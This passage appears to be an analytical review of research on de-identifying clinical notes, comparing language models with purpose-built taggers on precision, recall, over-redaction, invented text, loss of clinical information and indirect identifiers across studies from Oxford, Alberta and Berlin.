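Ten worked examples raised GPT-3.5's F1 to 0.831 (0.807–0.851), compared with 0.530 (0.514–0.547) with none. Recall hardly changed, so nearly all the gain came from precision, which must have risen from about 0.4 to 0.856. With few or no examples, the model removed diagnoses and details of pathology, and the added examples appear to have taught it to leave such text in place.

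Sousa and colleagues found that one example raised both precision and recall on the i2b2 notes. The prompts may explain the difference. Even the Oxford prompt with no full examples listed the categories and showed how to replace "Dr John Doe", so GPT-3.5 already had some guidance on what to look for.

The small models responded less predictably. Phi-3's F1 rose from 0.146 to 0.448, and Llama 3 did best with five examples. Kuo and colleagues report no change for Gemma, but its F1 fell from 0.089 to 0.041.

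Soltan told Oxford University Hospitals that these results offer hospitals a way to adopt the technology without labelling thousands of notes by hand. The evidence supports him for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. A hospital still needs some labelled records to check whether its chosen model works, and Gemma's results show the risk of skipping this.

### Over-redaction and invented text

Llama 3 had the highest recall of any detector, 0.990, because it deleted so much. Llama 3 and Phi-3 removed diagnoses and symptoms along with the identifiers. Unlike the clinicians in Alberta who graded wrong deletions in referral letters, the researchers did not grade how much each one mattered.

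A program can achieve high recall by deleting too much. One that deleted every word would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.0365 (the share of words that were personal) and an F1 of 0.070. Gemma's F1 with ten examples was lower, at 0.041.

The exact figures for the small models are doubtful, however. Gemma's precision and recall imply that it wrongly removed more words than the records contain, so the scoring may also have counted invented words. Llama 3's precision and recall give an F1 of 0.143, not the reported 0.198. Its precision also implies that it removed at least 40 ordinary words from a typical 131-word record, yet its output differed from the original by only about 71 characters per record, close to the 67 for a clinician's redaction. Added or missing words may have misaligned the word-by-word comparison. The researchers' reading of the output is better evidence of over-redaction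 than these precision scores.

To look for invented text, the researchers measured how much each output differed from the original, using Levenshtein distance and BLEU. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other. BLEU runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many short word sequences the two texts share.

| Detector | BLEU, no examples | BLEU, ten examples | Distance, no examples | Distance, ten examples |
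|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 50.5 | 52.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.838 | 0.932 | 87.6 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.259 | 0.693 | 465.0 | 106.0 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.396 | 0.663 | 836.3 | 281.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.071 | 0.031 | 749.3 | 741.8 |

A clinician's redaction had a BLEU score of 0.931 and Azure's 0.929. The researchers found no invented text in the output of the purpose-built tools.

The researchers also read 50 randomly chosen outputs from each model at each number of examples. With five examples or fewer, Llama 3 and Phi-3 sometimes added remarks about the task or long runs of punctuation. With ten, they saw neither problem. Gemma invented text throughout. It translated records into other languages, recommended treatment, and gave one patient a "prior trauma-related injury sustained one month back". A researcher who received that record could not tell that the injury was invented.

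Kuo and colleagues found no invented text from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. But finding none in 50 outputs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, or more than 200 of the 3,650 records. A small but serious change would also barely affect the similarity measures. Changing "no fracture" to "fracture" reverses the finding but adds only three to the edit distance.

How the team used the models probably explains much of this. In Dresden, where the same Llama 3 8B only filled in a form, little ordinary text was lost and the model could not add a sentence to a letter. The Oxford results are a poor guide to what small models can do when they only have to list what to remove.

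### From one kind of report to another

GPT-4's F1 was 0.949 (0.938–0.958) on histopathology reports but only 0.672 (0.580–0.744) on X-ray records from the upper-limb database. Kuo and colleagues point out that Oxford's histopathology reports follow a template, with specimen numbers and other identifiers in a consistent format. The X-ray reports are free text and contain many fracture names taken from people, such as "Smith fracture", a kind of broken wrist. Kraljevic and colleagues mention that older, rule-based software tends to delete this term.

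The share of personal words may also matter, since it differed between the sets of records. Suppose a detector finds 92% of personal words and wrongly deletes one ordinary word in 200. In 1,000 words of which 50 are personal, it removes 46 of them and about five ordinary words, so precision is 0.90. If only ten are personal, it removes about nine of them and still deletes about five ordinary words, so precision drops to 0.65 even though the detector is no worse at recognising either kind of word. This could explain some of GPT-4's fall, though it would affect the other detectors too.

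The fine-tuned AnonCAT varied least between types of report, followed by Azure. AnonCAT had an advantage because its 365 training records included some from every set. Azure's consistency is more impressive because it had no local training.

Azure did much worse on radiology reports from the University of Pennsylvania. In *Improving the Performance of Radiology Report De-identification with Large-Scale Training*, Prakash, Attias and colleagues (2025) found that it had a recall of 0.795 and an F1 of 0.747, compared with an F1 of 0.960 for their own tagger.

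Prakash and colleagues used a method that favoured their own tagger. To avoid sending real identifiers to Microsoft, they first used the tagger to find identifiers and replace them with invented ones. The list of replacements then served as the answer key. If the tagger had missed a real name, the name stayed in the report, and Azure was penalised for finding it. They acknowledge that they measured the commercial services against their own model's decisions.

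They also matched each service's categories to their own, whereas the Oxford team accepted a removal under any label. Azure scored an F1 of 0.141 on the names of healthcare workers in the Pennsylvania test, but in Oxford it found 97.6% of names, nearly all of which belonged to staff. Differences in labelling and scoring are a more likely explanation for most of this gap than Azure being that much worse at recognising American doctors.

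## Alberta referral letters: what is lost when too much is removed

Kuo and colleagues counted every wrongly deleted word in the Oxford records as one error, whether it was a diagnosis or a greeting. Aghakasiri and colleagues at the University of Alberta asked clinicians which wrong deletions mattered.

Their review of earlier work found little evidence about what is lost when too much is removed. Of the eight studies of generative models they tabulate, three give no precision figure, and two of those three give only accuracy. Some groups had not published their final prompts. Only Pissarra, Curioso and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Large Language Models for Clinical Text Anonymization*, had tried to measure how much clinical information remains after anonymization.

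### Letters and discharge summaries

The Alberta team used 204 letters in which physicians referred patients to rheumatologists. The letters were PDFs, some typed, some scanned and some handwritten, so the team first ran text-recognition software on them, which introduced errors. A computer scientist and a physician then removed the patients' details by hand, but left each patient's year of birth and the details of doctors and clinics. A program filled the gaps with invented details and garbled some of them to imitate the recognition errors. An average letter had 755 tokens, 35 of them personal.

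The second collection was 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, about twice as long on average, with invented details in place of the collection's placeholders.

The team prompted Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to return the whole letter with twelve types of patient detail replaced by labels. The prompt included one worked example. They compared Llama with Presidio, with a version of ClinicalBERT fine-tuned on i2b2, with those two tools in sequence, and with Deidentify, an open-source library that combines a trained tagger with pattern rules. They also adapted the standard tools, for example by adding rules for Canadian postal codes. The work took roughly 1,550 hours of GPU time, 1,350 of them on de-identification itself, so they tested only part of MIMIC-III.

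| Detector | Letters: precision | Letters: recall | MIMIC-III: precision | MIMIC-III: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Deidentify | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Presidio | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Presidio, fewer types | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

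Llama was far ahead on the letters, but ClinicalBERT was best on MIMIC-III. Settings also mattered a lot. When the team limited Presidio to a few entity types, such as people and phone numbers, its wrong deletions on MIMIC-III fell by about 90%, while its recall fell by only five points (last row).

F1 also fell by 5 to 25% as texts got longer. Other researchers had reported this weakness in generative models, but here ClinicalBERT and Deidentify had it too.

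### Why ClinicalBERT did so badly on the letters

By the published counts, Llama wrongly removed a similar share of ordinary tokens in both collections, 1.6% in the letters and 1.7% in the summaries. ClinicalBERT wrongly removed 18.7% in the letters and 0.6% in the summaries, so the reversal is mostly due to the change in ClinicalBERT's error rate.

The main reason is that the annotators of the Alberta letters did not count doctors' names, clinic addresses or fax numbers as personal, and referral letters are full of them. ClinicalBERT had learned to remove them. Its model card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, shows that staff and hospital names made up more than a quarter of its training labels. When it masked the referring doctor's name, as it had been trained to do, this was scored as an error. In MIMIC-III, the labels include institutions, locations and dates, so the same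 behaviour usually counted as correct.

By contrast, Llama's prompt matched the labels because it included instructions not to change years, ages or providers' details. The team had chosen it from several prompts because it had the highest recall on a tenth of the letters. Those letters appear to be among the 204 in the results, but excluding them hardly changes the scores, giving a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.78.

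A rough calculation suggests that the labels explain only part of Llama's lead in precision. In a sample of 500 wrong deletions by ClinicalBERT with Presidio, 328 were provider or clinic details. If these no longer count as errors, precision rises from 0.19 to about 0.41 for ClinicalBERT with Presidio, and from 0.75 to about 0.82 for Llama. Most of the other wrong deletions by ClinicalBERT with Presidio were harmless, such as dates of no medical interest and filler words.

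Aghakasiri and colleagues also attribute ClinicalBERT's success on MIMIC-III to its having been pretrained on that collection. Its training data may therefore have included some of the test summaries, though not the invented names. The pretraining probably helped less than it might seem. *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, the paper that introduced ClinicalBERT, reports that the model did worse than general BERT on two i2b2 de-identification tasks. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, a follow-up by the same team (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026), BERT and ClinicalBERT both reached 0.99 in precision and recall after fine-tuning on 1,000 MIMIC-III summaries.

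### Counting doctors and clinics as personal

In an appendix, the Alberta team scored 100 of the letters again, this time counting provider details as personal.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Deidentify | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Presidio | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Presidio, fewer types | 0.62 | 0.61 |

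Llama's precision fell from 0.75 to 0.63 and its recall from 0.99 to 0.81, although the paper states that every model's precision improved, with Llama's improving least. Llama still had the highest precision, by a small margin, but ClinicalBERT now missed fewer identifiers.

Llama seems to have had a different prompt this time, judging by the number of tokens removed. The 100 letters contain 82% of the text in the full set, and Presidio and ClinicalBERT removed about 82% as many tokens as before, as expected if their output had not changed. But Llama removed 19,898 tokens, more than twice as many as it had removed from all 204 letters. With the old prompt, it could not have reached a recall of 0.81. The appendix doesn't mention a new prompt, so it is unclear whether the lower scores reflect a harder task or a less carefully tuned prompt.

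The follow-up points to the prompt or the details of the labelling. Zambare and colleagues used the same 204 letters, with providers' names and all dates now marked as personal. On a fifth of the letters, Llama reached a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.98. BERT, fine-tuned on the other four-fifths, reached 0.99 on both. Llama's precision on letters from this collection has been 0.75, 0.63 and 0.92, depending on the labels, the prompt and the letters chosen.

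Neither way of labelling is wrong. Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Morpheus* that HIPAA's list does not require a hospital to remove its own name. A hospital studying how different clinics refer patients needs the clinic names, while one that publishes its letters may want them removed.

In the main results, a detector gets full credit for changing any part of a personal token. The appendix also gives results under a stricter rule, which requires the detector to remove the whole token. Under that rule, ClinicalBERT's recall on MIMIC-III falls from 0.95 to 0.88, but Llama's stays at 0.94. Llama then misses about half as many identifiers as ClinicalBERT, though it still deletes more ordinary text.

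### What the clinicians found

For three detectors on each collection, the team drew a random sample of 500 wrong deletions. A computer scientist and a physician decided whether each deletion had changed clinically relevant information, such as a drug, a dose or the word "stop" in "stop smoking". Physicians then graded the severity of the clinically relevant changes, rating it high if the change could affect diagnosis or treatment.

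On the letters, 89 of Llama's 500 wrong deletions were clinically relevant, compared with only 14 for ClinicalBERT with Presidio. Read alone, these figures make Llama look six times as harmful. But Llama made 2,404 wrong deletions in all, and ClinicalBERT with Presidio made 29,609. Multiplying each total by the share that was relevant gives an estimate of the damage:

- Llama: 89/500 × 2,404 ≈ 430 relevant losses
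- ClinicalBERT with Presidio: 14/500 × 29,609 ≈ 830 relevant losses

A larger share of Llama's errors were harmful, but it probably did about half as much damage as ClinicalBERT with Presidio. The share was low for ClinicalBERT with Presidio because it also removed thousands of fax numbers and clinic names, which made up most of its errors.

The table repeats the calculation for all six samples. The last two columns are arithmetic from the published counts, not results from the paper.

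| Collection and detector | Relevant, out of 500 | High severity | All wrong deletions | Estimated relevant losses | Per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters: Llama 3.3 | 89 | 67 | 2,404 | 430 | 2.1 |
| Letters: ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 14 | 10 | 29,609 | 830 | 4.1 |
| Letters: Deidentify, adapted | 22 | 15 | 18,485 | 810 | 4.0 |
| MIMIC-III: ClinicalBERT | 263 | 218 | 16,532 | 8,700 | 4.3 |
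| MIMIC-III: Llama 3.3 | 252 | 195 | 50,158 | 25,300 | 12.6 |
| MIMIC-III: Deidentify | 444 | 387 | 31,381 | 27,900 | 13.9 |

On MIMIC-III, about half of the wrong deletions by each model removed relevant information, but Llama made three times as many wrong deletions as ClinicalBERT, so its estimated damage is about three times as great. In each sample, 68 to 87% of the relevant losses were of high severity.

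Deidentify's 444 out of 500 may be the result of using a model trained on Dutch, which would probably mistake many English medical words for names. The Alberta paper does not name the model it used, but the ready-made models on Nedap's *deidentify* page are all for Dutch.

These estimates are rough. The estimate for ClinicalBERT with Presidio on the letters is based on only 14 cases, and its 95% interval is about 500 to 1,380 losses. Llama's is about 350 to 510. The two intervals barely overlap, so Llama probably did less damage, but this sample isn't enough to be sure. The uncertainty is larger if the errors cluster in a few letters. Losses are also counted in tokens, so losing a three-word drug name counts as three losses.

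The team also labelled complete passages to test an automatic measure, and these labels provide a second source of evidence. In the passages from letters, the annotators found relevant changes in 21 of 406 for Llama, 26 of 405 for ClinicalBERT with Presidio and 42 of 405 for Deidentify. Llama again did the least damage, though by a smaller margin. ClinicalBERT with Presidio did better than Deidentify, whereas the estimates showed little difference between those two. For MIMIC-III, the passages contradict the estimates. Llama had changed relevant information in 10 of 552 passages, compared with 37 of 550 for ClinicalBERT. The passages came from very few summaries, and if Llama badly damaged some summaries and left most intact, a small selection could easily miss the damaged ones. The estimate from 2,000 summaries deserves more weight, but the conflict is a reason not to rely on either figure.

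Some of the changes scored as Llama's errors were correct. Of its 500 sampled deletions on the letters, 23 were patient identifiers that the annotators had overlooked. At that rate, Llama found about 110 overlooked tokens in total, more than the 66 it missed. Some of its other changes were edits rather than deletions. Llama writes out the whole letter, so it can also correct the spelling of a drug name, and the scoring counts any changed token.

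Aghakasiri and colleagues count a patient's family status and employment as clinically relevant, because both can affect treatment. In the hospital note about Ruth Amadi's son, a psychiatrist might need to know that a headmaster brought him in, but that fact also helps a neighbour identify the boy. A detector that removed it would protect privacy by the European standard but lose clinical information by the Alberta one.

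A prompt can specify which of these a model should prefer. One prompt tested in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) ends with a list of things not to remove, including doses, laboratory values, ages under 90 and relationship words. A model that followed this list would leave "son" in the note.

### Measuring the loss with diagnosis codes

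Having clinicians read every output is too expensive, so Pissarra and colleagues looked for an automatic measure. They used a language model trained to predict which categories of ICD-10, the World Health Organization's list of diseases, apply to a note. They ran it on each note before and after de-identification, reasoning that removing a name should not change the diagnosis.

Their first measure compares the two sets of predicted categories. It keeps every category with a probability above 0.05 and calculates

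JSC = 100 × (categories predicted both times) / (categories predicted at least once)

JSC stands for Jaccard Similarity Coefficient. If the model predicts diabetes, asthma and hypertension from the original note but only diabetes and asthma after personal information is removed, the score is 67.

The second, NSDCG, has no cut-off. It checks whether the categories keep their order, with most of the weight on the likeliest ones:

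NSDCG = 100 × Σ wᵢ exp(zᵢ) / Σ wᵢ exp(sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the original note's score for its i-th most likely category, wᵢ is the corresponding probability, and zᵢ is the original note's score for the category ranked i-th after de-identification. For three categories with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, swapping the first two gives an NSDCG of 80, and swapping the last two gives 91.

On 19,994 MIMIC-III notes, both measures showed that KNEO, which replaces every word with a similar one, destroys the text. Its JSC was 19.1, while the other methods averaged 72.6. Fine-tuning helped models retain clinical information. Phi-2, with about 2 billion parameters, retained more after fine-tuning than Llama 3 70B did with only a prompt.

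The same group had to find a new way of measuring recall, because a generative model may rephrase the text, which breaks the link between each original word and its label. They slide a window along the new text and look for the closest match to each identifier:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer string)

An identifier counts as removed if no match reaches a similarity of 0.85. Changing "Mr Pell" to "Mr Bell" would give a similarity of 0.857, so the name would count as still present. A stricter version, for full names and other direct identifiers, gives a note credit only if all of them are removed. The method also produces false alarms. For example, "Tim" matches the start of "time" perfectly. The team limited these by searching only the most similar sentence.

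### Why diagnosis codes miss most of the damage

The Alberta team compared JSC with the annotators' judgements on ten letters and ten MIMIC-III summaries, each processed by three detectors. A useful measure should rise with the share of text that the annotators considered clinically unchanged, so its correlation with that share should be close to 1. JSC's correlation was −0.34 on the letters and 0.04 on the summaries.

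One reason is that most losses of clinical detail don't change the diagnosis. If a letter about rheumatoid arthritis loses the dose of methotrexate, the drug that treats it, the diagnosis and its code stay the same. The same is true of a test result, a past operation or the patient's job.

The codes can also change when nothing of clinical value is missing. Pissarra and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train the prediction model on de-identified text, and that small departures from the usual form of a note can disrupt its predictions. A note full of placeholders departs from that form, which would help to explain why even good methods averaged only 72.6.

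### Asking a language model what changed

The Alberta team's replacement, CIRE (Clinical Information Retention Evaluation), measures directly how much clinical information is kept. A program aligns the original and de-identified texts and cuts both into chunks of 20 tokens. For each pair of chunks, Llama 3 answers yes or no to whether any clinically meaningful information has changed. Under the prompt, a lost drug, test result or age counts as a change, but a masked name, hospital or test date does not. The score is the share of chunks with no such change.

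CIRE's correlation with the annotators was 0.78 on the letters but 0.40 on the MIMIC-III summaries. Its individual answers were less reliable. On the letters used to develop it, it missed between 29% and 46% of the chunks that the annotators had marked as changed. On Llama's MIMIC-III output, it raised 72 alarms, and the annotators agreed with eight of them.

Across all 204 letters, ClinicalBERT with Presidio had a CIRE score of 0.95, Llama 0.93 and Deidentify 0.90. Llama ranks second by this measure but first in the estimates from the clinicians' review. During development, CIRE detected 71% of Llama's relevant changes but only 54% of those made by ClinicalBERT with Presidio, so the latter's score may be too high. CIRE also counts a chunk only once, however many facts the chunk loses.

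The choice of judge also affects the rankings. Two Qwen models ranked the three detectors in the same order as Llama 3.3, but the small Llama 3.1 8B ranked ClinicalBERT with Presidio last. Aghakasiri and colleagues call the rankings consistent, but this is true only if Llama 3.1 8B is excluded. In the follow-up on MIMIC-III, only Presidio had a clearly different CIRE score, at 0.89. Llama scored 0.98 and BERT 0.99, although Llama's precision was 0.75 and BERT's was 0.99.

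### Simpler counts from 2026

*MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) returns to counting and reports the share of non-personal characters that each detector removed from primary-care text. A detector from OpenAI removed 11.46%, one from OpenMed 8.25% and one of the project's own models 0.29%. This share is easy to calculate and compare, but it gives a character in a dose the same weight as a character in a greeting.

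Rorris and colleagues instead marked in advance which items had to stay unchanged. They tested Morpheus, their own program for Greek, on 500 discharge notes written by a language model. Morpheus altered 190 of the 6,747 marked diagnoses, drugs, measurements and similar items, or 2.8%. Rorris and colleagues compare this with an earlier study by Meystre and colleagues, in which a de-identification system's removals exactly matched 0.81% of the annotated clinical information and partly overlapped another 1.78%.

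Three-quarters of the altered items were drug names or medical terms that contain a surname. Morpheus replaces whatever it removes with an invented name, so these errors leave no gap in the text. A researcher may find an invented surname in place of a drug name, or the name of a disease that doesn't exist.

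## Discharge summaries in Berlin: relatives, staff roles and life circumstances

The Oxford and Alberta tests stopped after a detector had dealt with names, dates and numbers. *Beyond De-Identification* (Baroud, Raithel and colleagues, 2025) covers the identifying details that remain after that step. The researchers, who work in Berlin, used 100 American discharge summaries from MIMIC-III in which placeholders had replaced the direct identifiers. They marked every remaining phrase that might help somebody work out who the patient was, and found 6,199, about 62 per summary.

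They had particular readers in mind, including acquaintances, relatives and hospital staff. Somebody who saw a car crash might recognise it in a note, or search online for reports of it. Criminal records are public in the United States, so even a stranger can look up a conviction. A mention of prison may also reveal the patient's exact address.

### Nine kinds of indirect identifier

The researchers invented the examples in the table rather than print text from real patients. The last column shows how closely the two annotators agreed, with 1 meaning complete agreement.

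| Category | Invented example | Phrases marked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | "postoperative day number 5" | 4,006 | 0.89 |
| Healthcare facilities and staff | "nursing team" | 1,421 | 0.85 |
| Family | "daughter serves as her health care proxy" | 273 | 0.87 |
| Lifestyle | "reports sticking to low-sodium diet" | 144 | 0.88 |
| Appearance | "freshly healed scar behind right ear" | 132 | 0.62 |
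| Circumstances | "crashed his car into a dumpster" | 99 | 0.59 |
| Socio-economic and criminal history | "is a retired police officer" | 59 | 0.78 |
| Other (languages, ethnicity, sexual orientation) | "Caucasian" | 33 | 0.52 |
| Details about a direct identifier | "lives in a halfway house" | 32 | 0.41 |

The scheme puts relationships under family. It splits role nouns between two categories, one for the patient's own job and one for medical staff, which also includes wards, laboratories and departments. Descriptive references are divided among circumstances, appearance and details. The scheme marks facts about the patient rather than every mention of every person, the rule Pilán and colleagues applied to court judgments.

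In the hospital note about Ruth Amadi's son, "The headmaster of Colby School drove him in" would count as a circumstance, because that category covers how a patient reached the hospital. "Ruth Amadi's son" would probably count as family, but "the boy" fits none of the nine categories.

Casey, Dunbar and colleagues (2025) arrived at a different list of indirect identifiers in *Privacy-Aware, Public-Aligned*. They used a program to group similar sentences from about 89,000 discharge summaries, all from 2022, from three NHS Lothian hospitals in Scotland. They then checked each group's label for privacy risks and read the reports behind the risky ones. They found six kinds of indirect identifier: unusual diseases or medical events, social circumstances, locations and organisations, mental health, police, and crime. When one of these appeared, others often followed in the patient's later reports.

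The Lothian study was exploratory and gives no recall for any of the six. A method that looks for groups of similar sentences may also do worst on one-off details, which are the most revealing. The study's list includes the patient's own illness, which the Berlin scheme leaves out. A rare disease can identify a patient as easily as an unusual job can, but few researchers would have a use for a note without the diagnosis.

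### How far annotators agree

Two researchers, neither with medical training, marked all 100 of the Berlin group's summaries independently and then settled their differences by discussion. To measure agreement before the discussion, they counted a match when two phrases shared at least one token and had the same category:

F1 = 2 × matches / (phrases marked by A + phrases marked by B)

Agreement between annotators was 0.87 overall, but that figure mostly reflects the time phrases, and the unweighted average of the nine categories was 0.71. For details, agreement was only 0.41. If each annotator had marked 32 details, the number in the final version, they would have agreed on about 13.

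Some of these disagreements were probably about which category a phrase belonged to, not whether it was revealing. "Lives in a halfway house" counts as an address detail, while living in subsidised housing counts as socio-economic history. The choice of label would not matter to a hospital that masks both categories.

Even so, a detector's recall on details depends heavily on which phrases the annotators agreed on in those discussions. Two other annotators might have agreed on a different set, which would have changed the detector's score.

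In *MultiGraSCCo*, the group (Baroud, Otto and colleagues, 2026) later expanded the scheme to 13 categories and applied it to 63 synthetic German clinical texts, with a discussion after every 15. Agreement was 0.85 on family and 0.61 on circumstances, close to the earlier results, but only 0.33 on socio-economic and criminal history, compared with 0.78 on the American summaries. The German texts had just 14 phrases of that last type. Other researchers had already marked the same texts for HIPAA's 18 types plus professions, with agreement of about 0.97, though on a different measure.

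Annotators in Scotland also had difficulty with occupations. Casey and colleagues had them mark direct identifiers in discharge summaries at three regional data centres. Agreement at the three centres was 0.99, 0.93 and 0.71 for titles such as "Dr", but 0.79, 0.69 and 0.63 for occupations. For example, the annotators disagreed about whether the occupation matters in "the police found the patient". The Berlin scheme would class this phrase as a circumstance, since it reveals a good deal about the patient and almost nothing about any police officer.

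### Fine-tuned taggers

The Berlin group fine-tuned BERT on 75 of the summaries and tested it on the other 25, which contained 1,560 marked phrases. A year later, in *DP-IPI*, Baroud, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) trained a larger tagger, RoBERTa-large, and tested it on the same phrases.

| Category | Phrases in test | BERT precision | BERT recall | RoBERTa-large recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
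| Time | 1,006 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Healthcare facilities and staff | 362 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Family | 73 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Lifestyle | 35 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Circumstances | 30 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Appearance | 29 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Socio-economic and criminal history | 14 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Other | 7 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Details about a direct identifier | 4 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
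| All | 1,560 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

BERT's overall recall of 0.93 mostly reflects its performance on time expressions, which make up nearly two-thirds of the test. Excluding them lowers recall to about 0.85, and also excluding facilities and staff lowers it to about 0.71. BERT found seven of the 30 life circumstances, but if it had found none, its overall recall would still have rounded to 0.92.

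BERT found 70 of the 73 family phrases, so a tagger can learn to find relatives once annotators have marked them. The detectors in earlier sections missed "son" and "daughter" largely because finding relatives wasn't part of their task. Family phrases are probably easy to learn because most contain one of a few dozen words. The result for facilities and staff is almost as good, but the paper does not separate "nursing team" from "ICU", so it isn't clear how much of the 0.92 comes from role nouns.

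Circumstances, which include car crashes, refused medicines, complaints and attacks on staff, have no such vocabulary. Baroud and colleagues attribute the weak results to varied wording and a shortage of examples. The shortage can't be the whole explanation, because BERT did much better on phrases about jobs, housing and crime, even though it had only 45 of them to learn from, compared with about 69 circumstances.

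Disagreement between the annotators can't fully explain this either. On facilities and staff, BERT's F1 against the final answers was 0.85, the same as the annotators' F1 against each other. On life circumstances, BERT's F1 was 0.20, while the annotators' was 0.59. The annotators found these phrases hard to agree on, but BERT was far worse at finding them than either annotator would have been.

Recall estimates for the small categories are imprecise. The 95% interval for recall is about 0.12 to 0.41 for circumstances (seven of 30 found) and about 0.45 to 0.88 for socio-economic and criminal history (ten of 14 found). The four details are too few to support any conclusion, even about the apparent drop from BERT to RoBERTa-large.

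A phrase counted as found if the tagger marked any part of it under the right category. A tagger that marked only "daughter" would therefore get full credit while leaving "serves as her health care proxy" in the text. Marking the whole phrase under the wrong category would earn no credit, even though the phrase would be removed. A hospital that wants to know what would remain in its notes needs to count the words removed under any label, as Kuo and colleagues did in Oxford.

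RoBERTa-large improved on BERT in most categories, but it still missed 19 of the 30 circumstances. Baroud and colleagues also tried DeBERTa and a biomedical version of RoBERTa, and all their taggers had an overall recall between 0.92 and 0.94. Another tagger of the same general kind is unlikely to fix the problem without more marked-up examples.

### Prompted language models

The Berlin group also asked general language models to find the phrases, without training them further. It refined the prompts automatically with a tool called DSPy. Each model received one sentence and one category at a time and had to return a list of phrases in a fixed format.

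| Model | Precision, no examples | Recall, no examples | Precision, three examples | Recall, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.48 | 0.47 | not tested | not tested |

Every model found fewer than half of the phrases. Without examples, Llama returned more than 11 wrong phrases for every correct one. Three worked examples lowered recall for every model given them, whereas a single example raised recall for the models that Sousa and colleagues tested on i2b2.

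Baroud and colleagues report that the models sometimes ignored the required format, sometimes changed the wording of a phrase while copying it, and often returned phrases that were irrelevant or not in the text. The first two are partly failures of copying. A model that recognises a revealing phrase but alters it in the answer gets no credit, and, as with NAV's lists of strings, the phrase would stay in the note.

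The set-up also put the prompted models at a disadvantage. BERT processed a whole section of a summary at once, while the prompted models were given single sentences, without the context that might show why a detail mattered. The annotators' rules are also hard to guess; for example, the time of a blood test counts as an identifier, but how long a symptom lasted does not. BERT could learn these rules from more than 4,600 marked phrases, while the prompted models had a short definition.

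The researchers say that comparing BERT with untrained models "would be unfair", and that they included the models only as another baseline. They suggest trying bigger models or training them on the marked summaries. Elsewhere they are less careful, and treat the gap as a reason to doubt that language models suit the task. Qwen2.5 72B, the one large model they tried, had no better recall than Mistral 7B, which gives that doubt some support, although they ran the larger model in a compressed form. All four models date from 2024.

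The paper leaves a bigger gap in the evidence by not reporting recall by category for the prompted models. Time expressions, facilities and staff make up 88% of the test, leaving 192 phrases in the other seven categories. Mistral's recall of 0.47 could mean that it found all 192 and 40% of the rest, or none of them and 54% of the rest. So the result does not show whether a prompted model is better or worse than BERT at noticing a relative, a retired police officer or a car crash, where one would expect its wider knowledge of language to help.

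### Rewriting the phrases

Deleting all 62 phrases found in a summary would remove times of blood tests and family histories of heart disease. Baroud and colleagues designed DP-IPI to replace the words instead. It uses RoBERTa-large to find the phrases and a second model to suggest words that fit the context, then picks each replacement partly at random. It leaves all other words unchanged.

The random choice follows a rule called differential privacy, which limits how much a replacement can reveal about the original. For a replacement y and any two possible originals x and x′,

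Pr(y | x) ≤ e^ε × Pr(y | x′)

A small ε means that the replacement reveals little about the original word. The team used values from 25 to 100 for each word. At 25, e^ε is about 72 billion, so the rule allows a replacement to be up to 72 billion times more likely for one original word than for another. That is hardly a guarantee, and it covers only the words that the tagger found. Tests are therefore needed to judge whether the method protects anyone.

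The tests used admission notes built from MIMIC-III summaries. In one test, a language model wrote a description of each patient from the original note, and a classifier learned to match descriptions to patients. The model then wrote new descriptions from the rewritten notes, and the classifier had to pick the right patient from 50 or 500 candidates. The table gives the results at ε = 25, alongside those for an earlier method that rewrites every word. The two prediction tasks measure how useful the notes remain, on a scale where 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

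| Test | De-identified notes | Every word rewritten | Only marked phrases rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients matched, 50 candidates | 99.6% | 26.8% | 26.0% |
| Patients matched, 500 candidates | 99.3% | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| Identifiers left per note, as counted by GPT-4o mini | 14.3 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Predicting death in hospital | 76.1 | 66.8 | 75.4 |
| Predicting procedures | 80.1 | 66.9 | 80.1 |

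Rewriting only the marked phrases made patients about as hard to match as rewriting everything, and it hardly worsened prediction, which is a strong argument for finding the revealing phrases first. Both descriptions of a patient came from the same note, which makes the 99% match rate before rewriting less alarming. The test does not measure what an acquaintance, who would know different things about the patient, could infer.

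Because the tagger misses some phrases, the team also tried adding light noise to all the other words. Matches among 500 candidates fell from 8.0% to 2.5%, but the score for predicting procedures dropped to 74.2. GPT-4o mini also found more surviving identifiers, 4.8 per note instead of 3.0, so the extra noise improved privacy by one measure and worsened it by the other.

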